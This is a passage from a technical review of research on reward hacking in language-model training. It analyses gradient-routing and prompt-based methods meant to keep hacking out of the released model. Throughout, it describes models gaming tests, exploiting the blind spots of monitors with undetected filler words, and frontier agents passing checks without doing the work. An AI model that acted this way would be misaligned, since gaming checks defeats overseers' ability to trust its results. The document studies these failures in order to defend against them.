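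With this mix, the deployed subnetwork hacked less than under any other method compared, and it did the intended tasks better than the base model. The full model hacked in both detectable and undetectable ways, without learning to prefer the forms that the monitor misses. However, GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than the reward penalty.

### What a penalized anchor rollout teaches

A question from object_qa illustrates the effects and limits of the penalty on anchor rollouts. A correct answer to "What color is a banana?" earns 1.0, and each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" adds 0.1. The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". Suppose a group contains one answer of each of the four kinds in the table. The advantages follow from GRAFT's rules, including its unflagged-only baseline for full-model rollouts.

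| Answer | Original reward | Flagged | Advantage in a full-model group | Advantage in an anchor group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1.0 | No | −0.12 | +0.92 |
| Actually yellow | 1.1 | Yes | +0.12, removable part only | −0.57 |
| Indeed yellow | 1.1 | No | +0.12 | +1.00 |
| Actually green | 0.1 | Yes | −2.26, removable part only | −1.35 |

The penalty works as intended on the flagged answers. In the anchor group, "actually yellow" goes from one of the best answers to one of the worse ones, and the plain answer gains. But "indeed yellow" still has the highest advantage in the group.

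The problem gets worse once the deployed subnetwork has stopped using the flagged words and answers every question correctly. Let a fraction $q$ of its answers in a group contain "indeed", and let the rest be plain. The mean reward is $1 + 0.1q$ and the standard deviation is $0.1\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the advantage of an answer with "indeed" is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-q)}{0.1\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

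Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as a bonus of 10 when nothing else in the reward varies within the group. If only one answer out of 32 earns the bonus by containing "indeed", its advantage is about 5.6 with either bonus.

In full-model groups, a high hack rate reduces this pressure. If the full model adds "indeed" to 90% of its answers and uses no flagged words, the advantage is only 0.33. The deployed subnetwork rarely uses the word, so a single use in an anchor group is strongly reinforced. The entire update then goes to the kept part. Penalized anchors thus use the monitor's verdict as a reward signal, something GRAFT otherwise avoids.

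### Training without anchor rollouts

Leaving out the anchors avoids this exposure, and the deployed subnetwork then hacked about as rarely as the base model in the toy tasks. However, its performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six tasks and below the base model's in a third. The low hack rate is weak evidence of protection in the two worst tasks, because a network that can no longer do the task may also be unable to hack.

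Ward and colleagues don't identify the cause. The two adapters may learn to offset each other. The loss in the toy tasks includes a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, for drifting from the frozen base model. On full-model rollouts, this penalty applies to the full model and never to the deployed subnetwork alone. Suppose that flagged hacks raise the removable part's score for a word by 6. On unflagged rollouts, the KL penalty acts on both parts to push the word's probability back down. If the kept part contributes −3, the full model gives the word a moderate score of +3, but the deployed subnetwork scores it −3 after ablation. This hardly matters for one filler word, but if the same thing happened to many internal features, the deployed subnetwork could become incoherent.

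Anchor rollouts would limit this effect because they apply the KL penalty directly to the deployed subnetwork. They also reward the subnetwork for correct answers it produced without the removable part. The explanation would also fit the 8-billion-parameter runs, which used no KL penalty and did well without anchors. But those runs were also shorter and used a far larger model. An experiment that varied only the KL penalty would help separate its effect from those of run length and model size.

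### Anchor prompts without a loophole

The other way to avoid the exposure is to sample anchors only from prompts that can't be hacked. Ward and colleagues tried this with the half of each toy task that has no loophole. They used up to 16 full-model rollouts for each anchor rollout, again an anchor share of about 6%. The deployed subnetwork did not hack at all, and it improved at the intended task even at that ratio. On the same data, reward penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six tasks, even when half of all the rollouts came from prompts without a loophole.

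These anchors protect the deployed subnetwork from the hack, but they make it hard to tell where its skill came from. In the addition task, only sums above 1,000 have a loophole, and a model that learns to add the smaller numbers has learned most of what it needs for the larger ones. Ward and colleagues found that training on the prompts without a loophole often gave better task performance by itself, so they cannot rule out that the anchors taught the skill and the full-model rollouts contributed little.

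The one piece of counterevidence is that GRAFT needed fewer anchor rollouts to reach its final task performance, which suggests that the deployed subnetwork learned something from the full-model rollouts. The problem hardly arises on Countdown-Code, since training on the LeetCode anchors alone barely improved the model at Countdown. The toy experiment does show that the deployed subnetwork can learn without picking up the hack even when a large majority of the rollouts come from a hacking model.

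A different confound can arise when a rollout's source predicts its behaviour. The 2026 post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* trained Qwen3-4B on a programming task with a loophole. To save time, it added about four ready-made hacks to each batch of roughly 32 rollouts for the first 30 steps. It routed rollouts by comparing them with a direction in the network's activations, computed from pairs of cheating and honest solutions, rather than by using a monitor. After ablation, the model hacked in none of the test attempts, compared with 32% without routing.

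A direction computed from text about vampires and werewolves worked equally well. The author concluded that the routing had probably learned to distinguish the inserted rollouts from the model's own, because nearly all the hacks were inserted and all the honest attempts came from the model. Once the model generated every rollout itself, none of the directions separated hacks from honest solutions well enough to use for routing. GRAFT's monitors read the text of an answer, so this flaw doesn't directly affect the toy results. A study that mixes rollouts from several sources should still include hacks and honest attempts from each source.

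### From some anchors to only anchors

Raising the share of penalized anchors gives the deployed subnetwork more practice of its own but also more chances to discover the monitor's blind spot. The extreme case is a batch without any full-model rollouts. The kept part's gradient then reduces to

$$g_R = \frac{1}{|B_A|}\,\nabla_{\theta_R}\,\ell(\pi_R, B_A), \qquad r'(\tau) = r(\tau) - 2M(\tau),$$

where $B_A$ is the set of anchor rollouts, $\ell$ is the GRPO loss and $r'$ is the reward after the penalty. The removable part receives no gradient, so its output stays at zero. What remains is ordinary GRPO with a reward penalty, as Ward and colleagues note. (The penalty baseline in their comparison also trained both adapters and used penalties of 2, 5 or 10, depending on the task.)

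That baseline therefore shows the outcome that training approaches as the anchor share grows. It nearly eliminated detectable hacks, but the model often hacked in undetectable ways. In object_qa, the model consistently used "indeed". *Steering RL Training*, which compares several defences against reward hacking on another task, also reports cases in which a model learned to exploit flaws in monitors.

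Dropping the flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them had nearly the same outcome. Hacking rates were high, and almost all of the hacking was undetectable. Exact importance weighting amounts to filtering, so it would probably have failed too, on the same tasks where GRAFT's unweighted update worked.

Anchors made up a fifth of GRAFT's standard batch, and that share alone might only slow the same process down. Suppose that anchor rollouts are the only source of undetectable hacking in the deployed subnetwork. Let $z$ be the subnetwork's log-odds of hacking undetectably, let $\alpha$ be the share of anchors in a batch of fixed size, and let $h(z)$ be the rate at which $z$ would grow in a batch made up entirely of anchors. Then

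$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha\,h(z), \qquad T = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{z_0}^{z_1}\frac{dz}{h(z)},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $z_0$ to $z_1$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the hack takes five times as long to develop. A GRAFT run of 1,000 steps would expose the deployed subnetwork to the blind spot about as much as 200 steps with the penalty alone.

Ward and colleagues ran every method until its results levelled off, which suggests that GRAFT does more than delay the hack. But the learning rate also fell to zero over each run, and any method will level off when the updates become tiny. A better test would use longer runs at a constant learning rate and several anchor shares, since the toy experiments compared the standard share of penalized anchors only with the two extremes.

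The timing of the hacking suggests a process other than slow growth. In some of the toy tasks, the deployed subnetwork's hack rate fell only after the full model's reward had stopped rising. Stopping training as soon as the reward levelled off would therefore have produced a deployed model that hacked more than one trained for longer. In the gridworld, by contrast, early stopping helped the simple policy.

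The KL penalty may also explain this late drop. By that stage the full model hacks far more often than the base model, so on unflagged rollouts the penalty trains both adapters to hack less. The reward for flagged hacks encourages hacking, but it updates only the removable part. Ward and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Lower monitor recall

In the main comparison, the monitor caught every hack of the kind it could detect. Ward and colleagues then made it less reliable, so that it flagged each detectable hack with a probability of only 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. At each of these probabilities, GRAFT's models hacked less than those trained with a penalty, but again they often did worse at the intended task.

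These probabilities overstate the share of hacks the monitor catches because they leave out undetectable hacks. In object_qa, only about 20% of the model's hacks were detectable before training. With a recall of 0.1 on detectable hacks, the monitor would have flagged about 2% of all hacks at that point.

Low recall also weakens the penalty. With a penalty of 2 and a recall of $\rho$, a detectable hack that earns a bonus of $b$ changes the expected reward by $b - 2\rho$, so it raises the expected reward whenever $\rho$ is below $b/2$. The bonus is at most 0.3 in the three tasks with filler words, 0.9 in persona_qa and 1.0 in repeat_extra, which gives thresholds of 15%, 45% and 50%. At a recall of 10%, a detectable hack that earns the full bonus raises the expected reward in all five tasks, so the model can gain reward without exploiting a blind spot.

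If the monitor is equally unreliable on the anchor rollouts, they also reward detectable hacks when recall is 0.1. That would make GRAFT's results at this recall more impressive, because a fifth of the batch would directly reinforce hacking in the deployed subnetwork. But the test was easier in one respect because the additional misses were random, so the deployed subnetwork was trained on the same kinds of hack that the removable part had already learned from flagged examples.

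### When the full model never attempts the task

GRAFT failed on a variant of the sorting task because the full model stopped sorting altogether. In the original version, prompts without the loophole ask for only the sorted list, separated by spaces. Ward and colleagues removed this instruction, so the only remaining sign that a prompt had no loophole was that its list began with the largest number.

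Copying was so attractive because, on prompts with the loophole, it always earns the same total reward as perfect sorting and is far easier for a small model. On every prompt, the model earns the share of positions that match the sorted list. On prompts with the loophole, it also earns a bonus equal to the share of positions copied from the input, minus the share where the input and the sorted list already agree. For example, the list 2 8 5 1 9 sorts to 1 2 5 8 9, and the two lists agree in two of the five positions. A perfect sorter earns 1.0 with no bonus, while a model that copies the input earns 0.4 for the matching positions and a bonus of 0.6, which also adds up to 1.0.

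On a prompt without the loophole, sorting the list 9 2 5 1 8 earns 1.0, while copying it earns only 0.4. But the model did not respond to the sign and copied these lists too. If all 32 answers in a group are copies, they all earn 0.4, so the model learns nothing about sorting from that group.

Routing doesn't change the reward, so it gave the full model no incentive to start sorting again. A reward penalty does create that incentive, because sorting then earns a higher reward than the copies the monitor detects. In this variant, the penalty gave slightly better task performance than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues note that a better monitor would solve the problem by removing the reward for hacking entirely.

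In GRAFT's toy configuration, only the penalized anchor rollouts apply this kind of pressure. A larger share of anchor rollouts might therefore help with sorting, but it could also teach the deployed subnetwork to copy lists with commas, which the monitor misses. A few anchor prompts with a clearly stated output format and no loophole would give it safer practice.

### Swapping the monitor's blind spot

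GRAFT also failed in the addition task, as described earlier, after Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable words. The trained model then hacked about 60% of the time. A developer would not have foreseen this from the starting rates. After the swap, the monitor follows the same rule as the one in object_qa, where GRAFT worked: it flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but misses answers with only "indeed". In both tasks, the monitor misses about four in five hacks before training.

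The rollouts that the full model samples later in training probably matter more. In object_qa, ordinary training led to frequent use of both "indeed" and "actually", so the monitor would have had plenty of hacks to flag. Ward and colleagues had set up the addition task so that ordinary training would end in detectable hacks, which originally meant answers with "indeed". After the exchange, the full model probably still settled on "indeed", and most of its hacks went unflagged and trained both parts. Developers using GRAFT would need to keep estimating the monitor's recall as the full model's behaviour changes, for example by having people check a sample of the unflagged rollouts.

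## Experiments in which the training data comes from another model

When a model learns from its own rollouts, any change in its behaviour also changes its data, which makes the earlier results hard to interpret. If the kept part stays free of undetected hacks, the removable part may have weakened each hack's effect, or the full model may simply have sampled few such hacks. Supervised training on existing text can separate these explanations, because the share of hacks in the data stays the same whatever the model learns. This rules out preempted exploration and also prevents hacks that earn reward from becoming more frequent. If the kept part still stays free of undetected hacks, the reason must be how training on each hack updates the two parts.

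Fixed data also simplify the configuration mismatch. Because neither the full model nor the deployed subnetwork wrote the text, the only remaining difference is that the model trains mostly with the removable part on and is released without it.

### Hacks written by frontier models

Ward and colleagues tested a supervised version of GRAFT on Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size of the one in their Countdown-Code runs. The data were recordings of AI agents working in a computer terminal on tasks such as configuring a service or training a small model. The recordings come from *Terminal Wrench*, for which Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 such tasks from public benchmarks and added a prompt telling the agent to pass the automated check without doing the intended work. They confirmed that this was possible on 331 tasks. The collection contains 3,632 hacks by Claude Opus 4.6,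 Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and 2,352 honest solutions that the same models produced without the added prompt. About 60% of the hacks pass every test but implement no real logic. Some of the more elaborate ones replace system programs.

Ward and colleagues trained on 232 of the tasks and kept the other 99 for testing. They made half of the training attempts hacks and labelled a random 20% of the hacks, to imitate a monitor that never raises a false alarm but misses 80% of hacks.

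| Training attempts | Share of the data | Update to the kept part | Update to the removable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hacks | 10% | None | Doubled |
| Unlabelled hacks | 40% | Normal | Normal |
| Honest solutions | 50% | Normal | Normal |

Hacks therefore make up 44% of the attempts that train the kept part, the same share that would remain if the developers dropped the labelled ones. For a random 1% of the unlabelled attempts, the removable part is off and only the kept part learns. These attempts are the supervised counterpart of anchor rollouts. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded text, with no rewards or advantages.

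### Results on the held-out tasks

Each trained model then attempted the 99 held-out tasks, with up to 64 turns per attempt. An attempt counted as correct if it passed the task's own check and a language-model judge did not flag it as a hack. Ward and colleagues ran the test with and without the prompt that Bercovich and colleagues had used to elicit hacks.

With that prompt, GRAFT's deployed subnetwork did not hack on any task. The untrained Qwen3-32B hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, as did a model trained on data from which Ward and colleagues had removed every hack (oracle filtering). GRAFT solved as many tasks correctly as oracle filtering did. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on all the data and then deleted one, the remaining model hacked on roughly 80% of tasks, so GRAFT's reduction in hacking depends on routing.

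Each of these figures comes from a single training run, with one attempt per task. Zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the 30% figures are uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The gaps are too large to be explained by chance during testing, but nobody knows how much the results would vary between training runs.

Without the prompt, the benefit is unclear. Only ordinary training and training on the unlabelled data alone led to hacking on more than about 5% of tasks. GRAFT without routing also stayed below that level, and it solved more tasks than GRAFT.

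The labels also made the test easier than a real monitor would. Ward and colleagues chose the labelled examples at random, so those examples probably included every kind of hack in the unlabelled data. The experiment therefore shows that GRAFT can cope with many missed hacks, but not whether it can cope when a monitor misses every hack of a particular kind.

(A model that never hacks when told to is also not following instructions. The prompt describes an authorized test of the checking code, which is a legitimate request. Ward and colleagues offer the result only as evidence that GRAFT can strongly reduce a tendency.)

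### Why the model hacked less than before training

If GRAFT only kept the model from learning to hack, it could do no better than oracle filtering. The deployed subnetwork also lost a tendency to hack that the untrained model had. Ward and colleagues do not explain this, but a toy calculation suggests one way it could happen.

Let $p$ be the full model's probability of hacking on a training task, and let $r$ and $f$ again be the kept and removable parts' contributions to its log-odds. A small rise in the log-odds raises $\log p$ at the rate $1-p$ and lowers $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $p$. With the shares in the table, and ignoring the 1% of anchors, the two contributions change in proportion to

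$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dr}{dt} &= 0.4\,(1-p) - 0.5\,p = 0.4 - 0.9\,p, \\
\frac{df}{dt} &= 0.4\,(1-p) - 0.5\,p + 2 \times 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.6 - 1.1\,p.
\end{aligned}$$

The full model settles where the two rates cancel, at $p = 0.5$, which is the share of hacks in the whole data set. At that point, $r$ is still falling at a rate of 0.05 and $f$ is rising at the same rate. Hacks make up only 44% of the kept part's data, so training keeps pushing the kept part to lower the full model's hack rate, while the labelled hacks keep pushing the removable part to raise it. Deleting the removable part leaves only the downward push. If $r$ had reached −5, and the shift carried over to the prompt that asks for hacks, a hack rate of 30% would fall to 0.3%.

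Oracle filtering reduces $r$ much more slowly. On honest solutions alone, $r$ falls at a rate of $0.5\,p$. For a model that hacks on 1% of tasks, this rate is 0.005, a tenth of the rate under GRAFT, and it shrinks as hacks become rarer.

The calculation also gives roughly the right answer for GRAFT without routing. Suppose the untrained model hacks on 1% of tasks without the prompt. Each of the two adapters then has to add 2.3 to the log-odds to bring the full model to 50%. With one adapter deleted, the other's 2.3 would raise a 30% hack rate under the prompt to 81%, close to the measured 80%. But it would also give a rate of 9% without the prompt, which is higher than Ward and colleagues measured, so the calculation captures at best part of what happened.

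If the two parts do offset each other in this way, the effect helps when the behaviour is a hack but hurts when it is a useful skill. The toy tasks without anchors may be an example of the second case.

### Why unfiltered anchors did little harm

In this experiment, about 90 of every 10,000 training attempts were anchors, which trained only the kept part, and about 40 of those 90 were hacks. Training on these anchors alone would teach the kept part to hack 44% of the time. But they have little weight in training, and in the toy calculation, anchors stop the kept part's downward drift only when they make up more than about 22% of the unlabelled data.

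Ward and colleagues argue more generally that the hacks are tolerable because their share of a fixed data set can't grow. The last pass through the data still contains 40 hacks, even if the deployed subnetwork has started to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, rewarded hacks spread to later anchor rollouts, so the same small share could teach the deployed subnetwork to hack.

### Training the removable part first

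GRAFT's removable part learns alongside the kept part. Developers could also train it in advance on examples of the unwanted behaviour and then freeze it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, studied this in supervised training. They first trained a LoRA adapter on text that showed only an unwanted trait. With that adapter attached and frozen, they trained a second adapter on text that showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and finally discarded the first. (Equal gradients in two LoRA adapters are no obstacle here, because the frozen one doesn't learn.)

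In one of their nine experiments, the training text was French in a letter-shifting cipher, and they wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. A model trained without the frozen adapter slowly began to write coherent French in the cipher. With the adapter attached during training, the model learned ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word. A frozen removable part can therefore block a new capability as well as a disposition.

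On average across the nine experiments, the plain version of the method strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but the model learned less of the wanted trait than with two simpler methods, inoculation prompting and a fixed vector added to the activations. Riché and colleagues also tried gates that turn the frozen adapter down on some inputs. The gated versions preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, so it is uncertain how much better any of these versions is than the simpler methods.

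In controls run by Riché and colleagues, a frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had about the same effect as no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, though it suppressed the unwanted one less than the right adapter did. They suggest that the traits may have become conditional on the adapter's presence. If so, part of what the second adapter learned worked only in the configuration it was trained in, and some of the apparent suppression was a general loss from deleting the frozen adapter.

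GRAFT did better than this approach on Terminal Wrench, although Ward and colleagues used the same labelled hacks and the same 1% of anchors for both. The toy calculation suggests a possible reason. With $f$ fixed, $r$ stops falling once the full model hacks on 44% of the unlabelled tasks, whereas in GRAFT the removable part keeps rising and $r$ keeps falling. Each method was run only once, so the comparison is only suggestive.

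### Practice in the deployed configuration

Roland and colleagues, like Shilov and colleagues, run part of their pretraining without the removable parameters. Both can do this much more often than GRAFT can, because most pretraining text is unrelated to the subject they want to remove.

| Experiment | Text | Share that runs without removable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, bilingual stories | English stories | 25% |
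| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia | Articles outside biology | 10% |
| Roland and colleagues, children's stories | Topics to keep | 50% |
| Roland and colleagues, 800 million parameters | General text and code | 80% |
| Ward and colleagues, Terminal Wrench | Unlabelled attempts | 1% |

Shilov and colleagues reserve this practice for text that their classifier confidently places outside the subject. Uncertain text runs through the whole network, so that the removable part can absorb whatever the classifier missed. This is sensible, since the removable part cannot absorb anything from text that trains the kept part alone. On Wikipedia, the ablated model's performance on general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. That is a small loss, although the experiment does not show how much larger it would have been without the practice.

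Roland and colleagues run the remaining general text with one randomly chosen module switched on, so that the shared network works whether or not a module is present. Switching modules on too often made the model worse on both general text and the specialist subjects.

Roland and colleagues also found that a configuration can work even if it was never used in training. They never trained the model with all four specialist modules on together, yet it handled each subject about as well with all four on as with only one. LoRA adapters that they trained separately, however, generally interfered with one another when added together. They have no clear explanation for the difference. It may matter for GRAFT, whose 8-billion-parameter model also did well in a deployed configuration that had never generated a training rollout.

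### When the source of a rollout gives the hack away

Fixed data from another model can also make a method look better than it is if the hacks and the honest attempts come from different sources. The clearest case is the small 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B described earlier, in which routing worked just as well with a direction computed from text about vampires and werewolves. Even a random direction reduced hacking after ablation to 9%, compared with 32% without routing.

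Simple counting shows why a detector of foreign text does so well here. In a batch of four ready-made hacks and about 28 of the model's own rollouts, it flags only the ready-made hacks, so all of its flags are correct. If a fraction $h$ of the model's own 28 rollouts are hacks, it catches a share of all hacks equal to

$$\frac{4}{4 + 28h}.$$

That figure is 93% when the model hacks in 1% of its rollouts, but only 32% when it hacks in 30% of them. Including four ready-made honest solutions in each batch would have exposed the problem, because half of the flags would then have been wrong.

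The author next tested the directions on rollouts that all came from the model itself. The score, from 0 to 1, combined precision and recall, with more weight on precision. No direction computed without labelled rollouts scored above 0.45, and the vampire direction scored 0.37. A direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69, so even with perfect labels a single direction was a mediocre detector.

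In the corrected experiment, the author dropped the ready-made hacks and the routing, and used the direction only to choose starting values for two LoRA adapters, one pointing towards hacks and the other away from them. The author hoped that the first adapter would absorb the hacking without further help. Starting values would not affect the updates if the adapters were free matrices, as in the limiting case described earlier, but they could have some effect with low-rank adapters. The full model hacked in 52.9% of its test attempts. After the author reset the first adapter to its starting values, the model hacked in 19.5% of attempts and solved 17.2% of the problems without hacking.

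A control with the two directions swapped ended at 22% hacking and 15% solved. The author takes the gap as a sign that the direction matters, but it is much too small to show this, because a test on the author's 32 prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points at such rates. Removing half of a jointly trained pair could reduce hacking by itself, whichever way the halves initially point. The author's runs with other starting values don't rule this out, because they kept both halves. The missing control would train two adapters from ordinary random starting values and delete one at the end. The runs were also short, at 30 steps of about 32 rollouts each.

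### The same problem in Terminal Wrench

Ward and colleagues' supervised data have a milder version of this flaw. The three frontier models contributed similar shares of the hacks and the honest solutions in the full collection, so a model's writing style reveals little about whether a solution is a hack. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wrote 31% of the hacks and 26% of the honest solutions. But in the training data, every hack came from an agent instructed to hack, and every honest solution came from an agent without those instructions.

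Agents often mention their instructions, so removing the prompt from the training data, as Ward and colleagues did, leaves in remarks such as an agent's description of itself as an authorized tester. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) found in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that word counts from the first two actions almost perfectly separate the raw hacks from honest work, because the prompt is still visible there. Bercovich and colleagues had published a version of the hacks in which a language model rewrote the agents' comments to hide any reference to hacking, but Belenky and colleagues still flagged 34% of those attempts for remarks about the assigned role.

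Such remarks would make the removable part's task easier, because labelled and unlabelled hacks would share an obvious feature unrelated to the hack itself. The test results may also have been better because the test used the same prompt that had produced the training hacks. Deleting the removable part may have removed a response to that particular role along with a general tendency to hack. Tests with differently worded requests, or on hacks that agents came up with unprompted, would help to distinguish these two effects.

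The collection contains a partial remedy in the form of 1,216 attempts in which agents instructed to hack solved the task honestly. Ward and colleagues left these out, but adding them to the honest data would weaken the link between the instructions and the behaviour. It would also make the model that produced an attempt a new clue to whether the attempt was honest, because Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 38. Researchers would have to balance the data by both prompt and model, which would leave far fewer examples. Riché and colleagues avoided the problem more simply by training their frozen adapter on text from a different source than the main training data. This adapter suppressed the unwanted traits about as well as adapters trained on matching text, which it could not have done if it had only learned to recognize its source.

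The same difficulty arises when reinforcement learning mixes rollouts from the full model and the deployed subnetwork. At the end of the Countdown-Code runs, the full model hacked in 38% of its rollouts and the subnetwork in 1.6%. In an equal mix of these rollouts, a detector that flagged everything from the full model would catch 96% of the hacks, but 62% of its flags would be wrong. Researchers can rule out this shortcut by testing whether a detector separates hacks from honest attempts on the same prompts, using only the full model's rollouts.

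## Experiments in which the prompt, not the parameters, is changed

A system prompt, the instructions that developers place ahead of a user's message, can also give one network two configurations. Developers can sample rollouts with the prompt and then release the same weights without it. These experiments take fewer resources than training removable parameters, and in one of them, hacking spread to the released configuration through data that contained no hacks.

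Like a removable part, the prompt changes what the model samples during training and is absent at release. But the prompt is fixed during training, so it is closer to the frozen adapters that Riché and colleagues studied than to GRAFT's removable part. Developers also can't route gradients into it, so every update changes weights that they will release, and removing the prompt doesn't remove anything the model has learned. At best, the model learns to misbehave only when the prompt is present.

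### Learning to hack from honest solutions

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on short programming problems. Each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asks for the smallest of three numbers, but one of its tests expects the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails that test. The only way to pass is to write an exception for those inputs, and the researchers counted this as a hack.

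The experiment had three steps, which Azarbal and colleagues call re-contextualization:

1. GPT-4o-mini attempted the problems under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that took special cases. It hacked in 28% of its attempts.
2. The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any hacks that were left.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions without the system prompt.

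A control model was trained with the system prompt left in. Both models were then tested on new problems of the same kind, with and without the prompt. The control hacked less than it had before training. The model trained without the prompt hacked significantly more, even though every solution it had learned from was honest.

The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on hacks alone. This comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, and some of the hacking it taught may have depended on that prompt.

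### What the filter leaves in

GPT-4o-mini wrote out its reasoning before each solution, and the filter judged only the solution. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass them, and in 20% the model notices that one of them is wrong. In the trace for the smallest-number problem, the model notices the faulty test, considers adding a condition to get around it, and then writes the correct function. This is a reasonable response to the instruction in the system prompt, but training on the same text without the prompt teaches the model to think about getting around tests without being asked.

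This is the same update as computing the loss on the full model's rollouts with the removable part off, but with a prompt in place of the removable part. Let $x$ be a problem, $s$ the system prompt, and $H(\tau)$ equal to 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. In the control, the same configuration produces the solutions and learns from them, so the first step follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s)}\left[(1-H(\tau))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x, s)\right] = \nabla_\theta\,P(H = 0 \mid x, s),$$

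up to a positive factor for each problem. The filter provides the entire signal, and the signal is to hack less. Without the filter, the expected update would be zero.

Deleting the prompt changes this. Even without a filter, the update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\right] = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x, s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

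where the sampler $\pi(\cdot \mid x, s)$ stays fixed and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. The unprompted model moves towards everything the prompted model does. Filtering takes the hacks out of the material to be copied, but the prompted model's plans and its preoccupation with tests remain.

Made-up numbers show how this can raise the hack rate. Suppose a model hacks in 42% of attempts when its reasoning dwells on the tests and in 2% when it doesn't. If the system prompt makes it dwell on the tests 65% of the time, its hack rate is 28%, and its reasoning still dwells on the tests in 52% of its honest attempts. Now suppose training makes the unprompted model dwell on the tests in 52% of attempts too, and also halves the chance that such reasoning ends in a hack, to 21%. The trained model then hacks in about 12% of attempts.

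Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the model dwelt on the tests before training. If it did so in 10% of attempts, it would have hacked in 6% of all attempts, and training doubles that rate. If it did so in 80% of attempts, it would have hacked in 34%, and the same training cuts that rate by almost two thirds.

Azarbal and colleagues found this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o hacked more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before, hacked less. All three hacked more than their own controls, so deleting the prompt increased hacking in every case, even where training reduced it overall.

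### Objections to the experiment

The training set had only 146 examples, and a language model had judged which solutions were honest. Azarbal replied that the set was small enough for the researchers to check many of the solutions by hand. They found and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge because the model picked either an honest program or one with a special case.

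Another objection was that the filter might favour problems on which hacking is unnatural and the closest the model can get to it is talking about the tests. Sampling ten attempts per problem largely addresses this, because even a problem on which the model hacks 80% of the time yields at least one honest solution in ten attempts about 89% of the time.

The most important missing control is training on the code with the reasoning removed. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the only cause. Azarbal agreed that this control would be valuable, as would rewriting the reasoning. Another reader asked whether the effect depends on the initial hack rate, and the GPT-4.1 results suggest that it does. The reader also expected that much longer training would eventually reduce hacking. That would happen in the example above once dwelling on the tests stopped leading to hacks.

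Turner sees the result as evidence that training reinforces both a rewarded output and the computation behind it. A reader objected that gradients favour the easiest way to make the same tokens more likely, which need not be the computation that originally produced them. When a model has removable parameters and the loss is computed with them off, the computation that produced a rollout may be missing altogether, and the kept parameters then have to learn another way to produce the same text.

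Azarbal and colleagues tested the effect only on this coding task and its multiple-choice variant. They also say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

### Subliminal learning

The tendency to hack may also spread through something other than visible reasoning. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's traits even though the outputs show no sign of them. This appears to depend largely on the two models sharing a base model, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. A purely subliminal effect should have disappeared in those models, but every one still hacked more than its control. Something in the text itself must therefore have contributed, most likely the talk of passing tests.

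The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, but this is only weak evidence that subliminal learning added to it, because the models also differ in ability and in how often they hacked at the start. The answer-only control would help test this too.

The full model and the deployed subnetwork share a frozen base network and the kept part, so they should be unusually good candidates for subliminal learning. If developers trained the deployed subnetwork to imitate the full model's honest rollouts, the subnetwork might pick up a tendency to hack even if a perfect monitor checked the text. GRAFT avoids this effect on its main task because, as in the control with the prompt left in, the expected update is zero unless the reward or the filter distinguishes between rollouts. Nobody appears to have tested for subliminal learning between a full model and its own subnetwork.

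### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, which Ward and colleagues compared with GRAFT, a request for the unwanted behaviour stays in the prompt while the loss is computed and is removed only at release. This makes inoculation prompting more similar to GRAFT than the re-contextualization experiment is.

| Method | Configuration that samples | Configuration in the loss | Released configuration |
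|---|---|---|---|
| Re-contextualization | With prompt | Without prompt | Without prompt |
| Inoculation prompting, reinforcement learning | With prompt | With prompt | Without prompt |
| Inoculation prompting, existing text | Another source | With prompt | Without prompt |
| GRAFT, main task | Both parts on | Both parts on | Removable part off |

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique in four supervised settings. In one, the training solutions cheated on test cases, and the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to hard-code the answers. In another, the training data were maths problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn either to do the maths or to agree with the user. With the technique, models in all four settings learned less of the unwanted behaviour and nearly as much of the useful skill.

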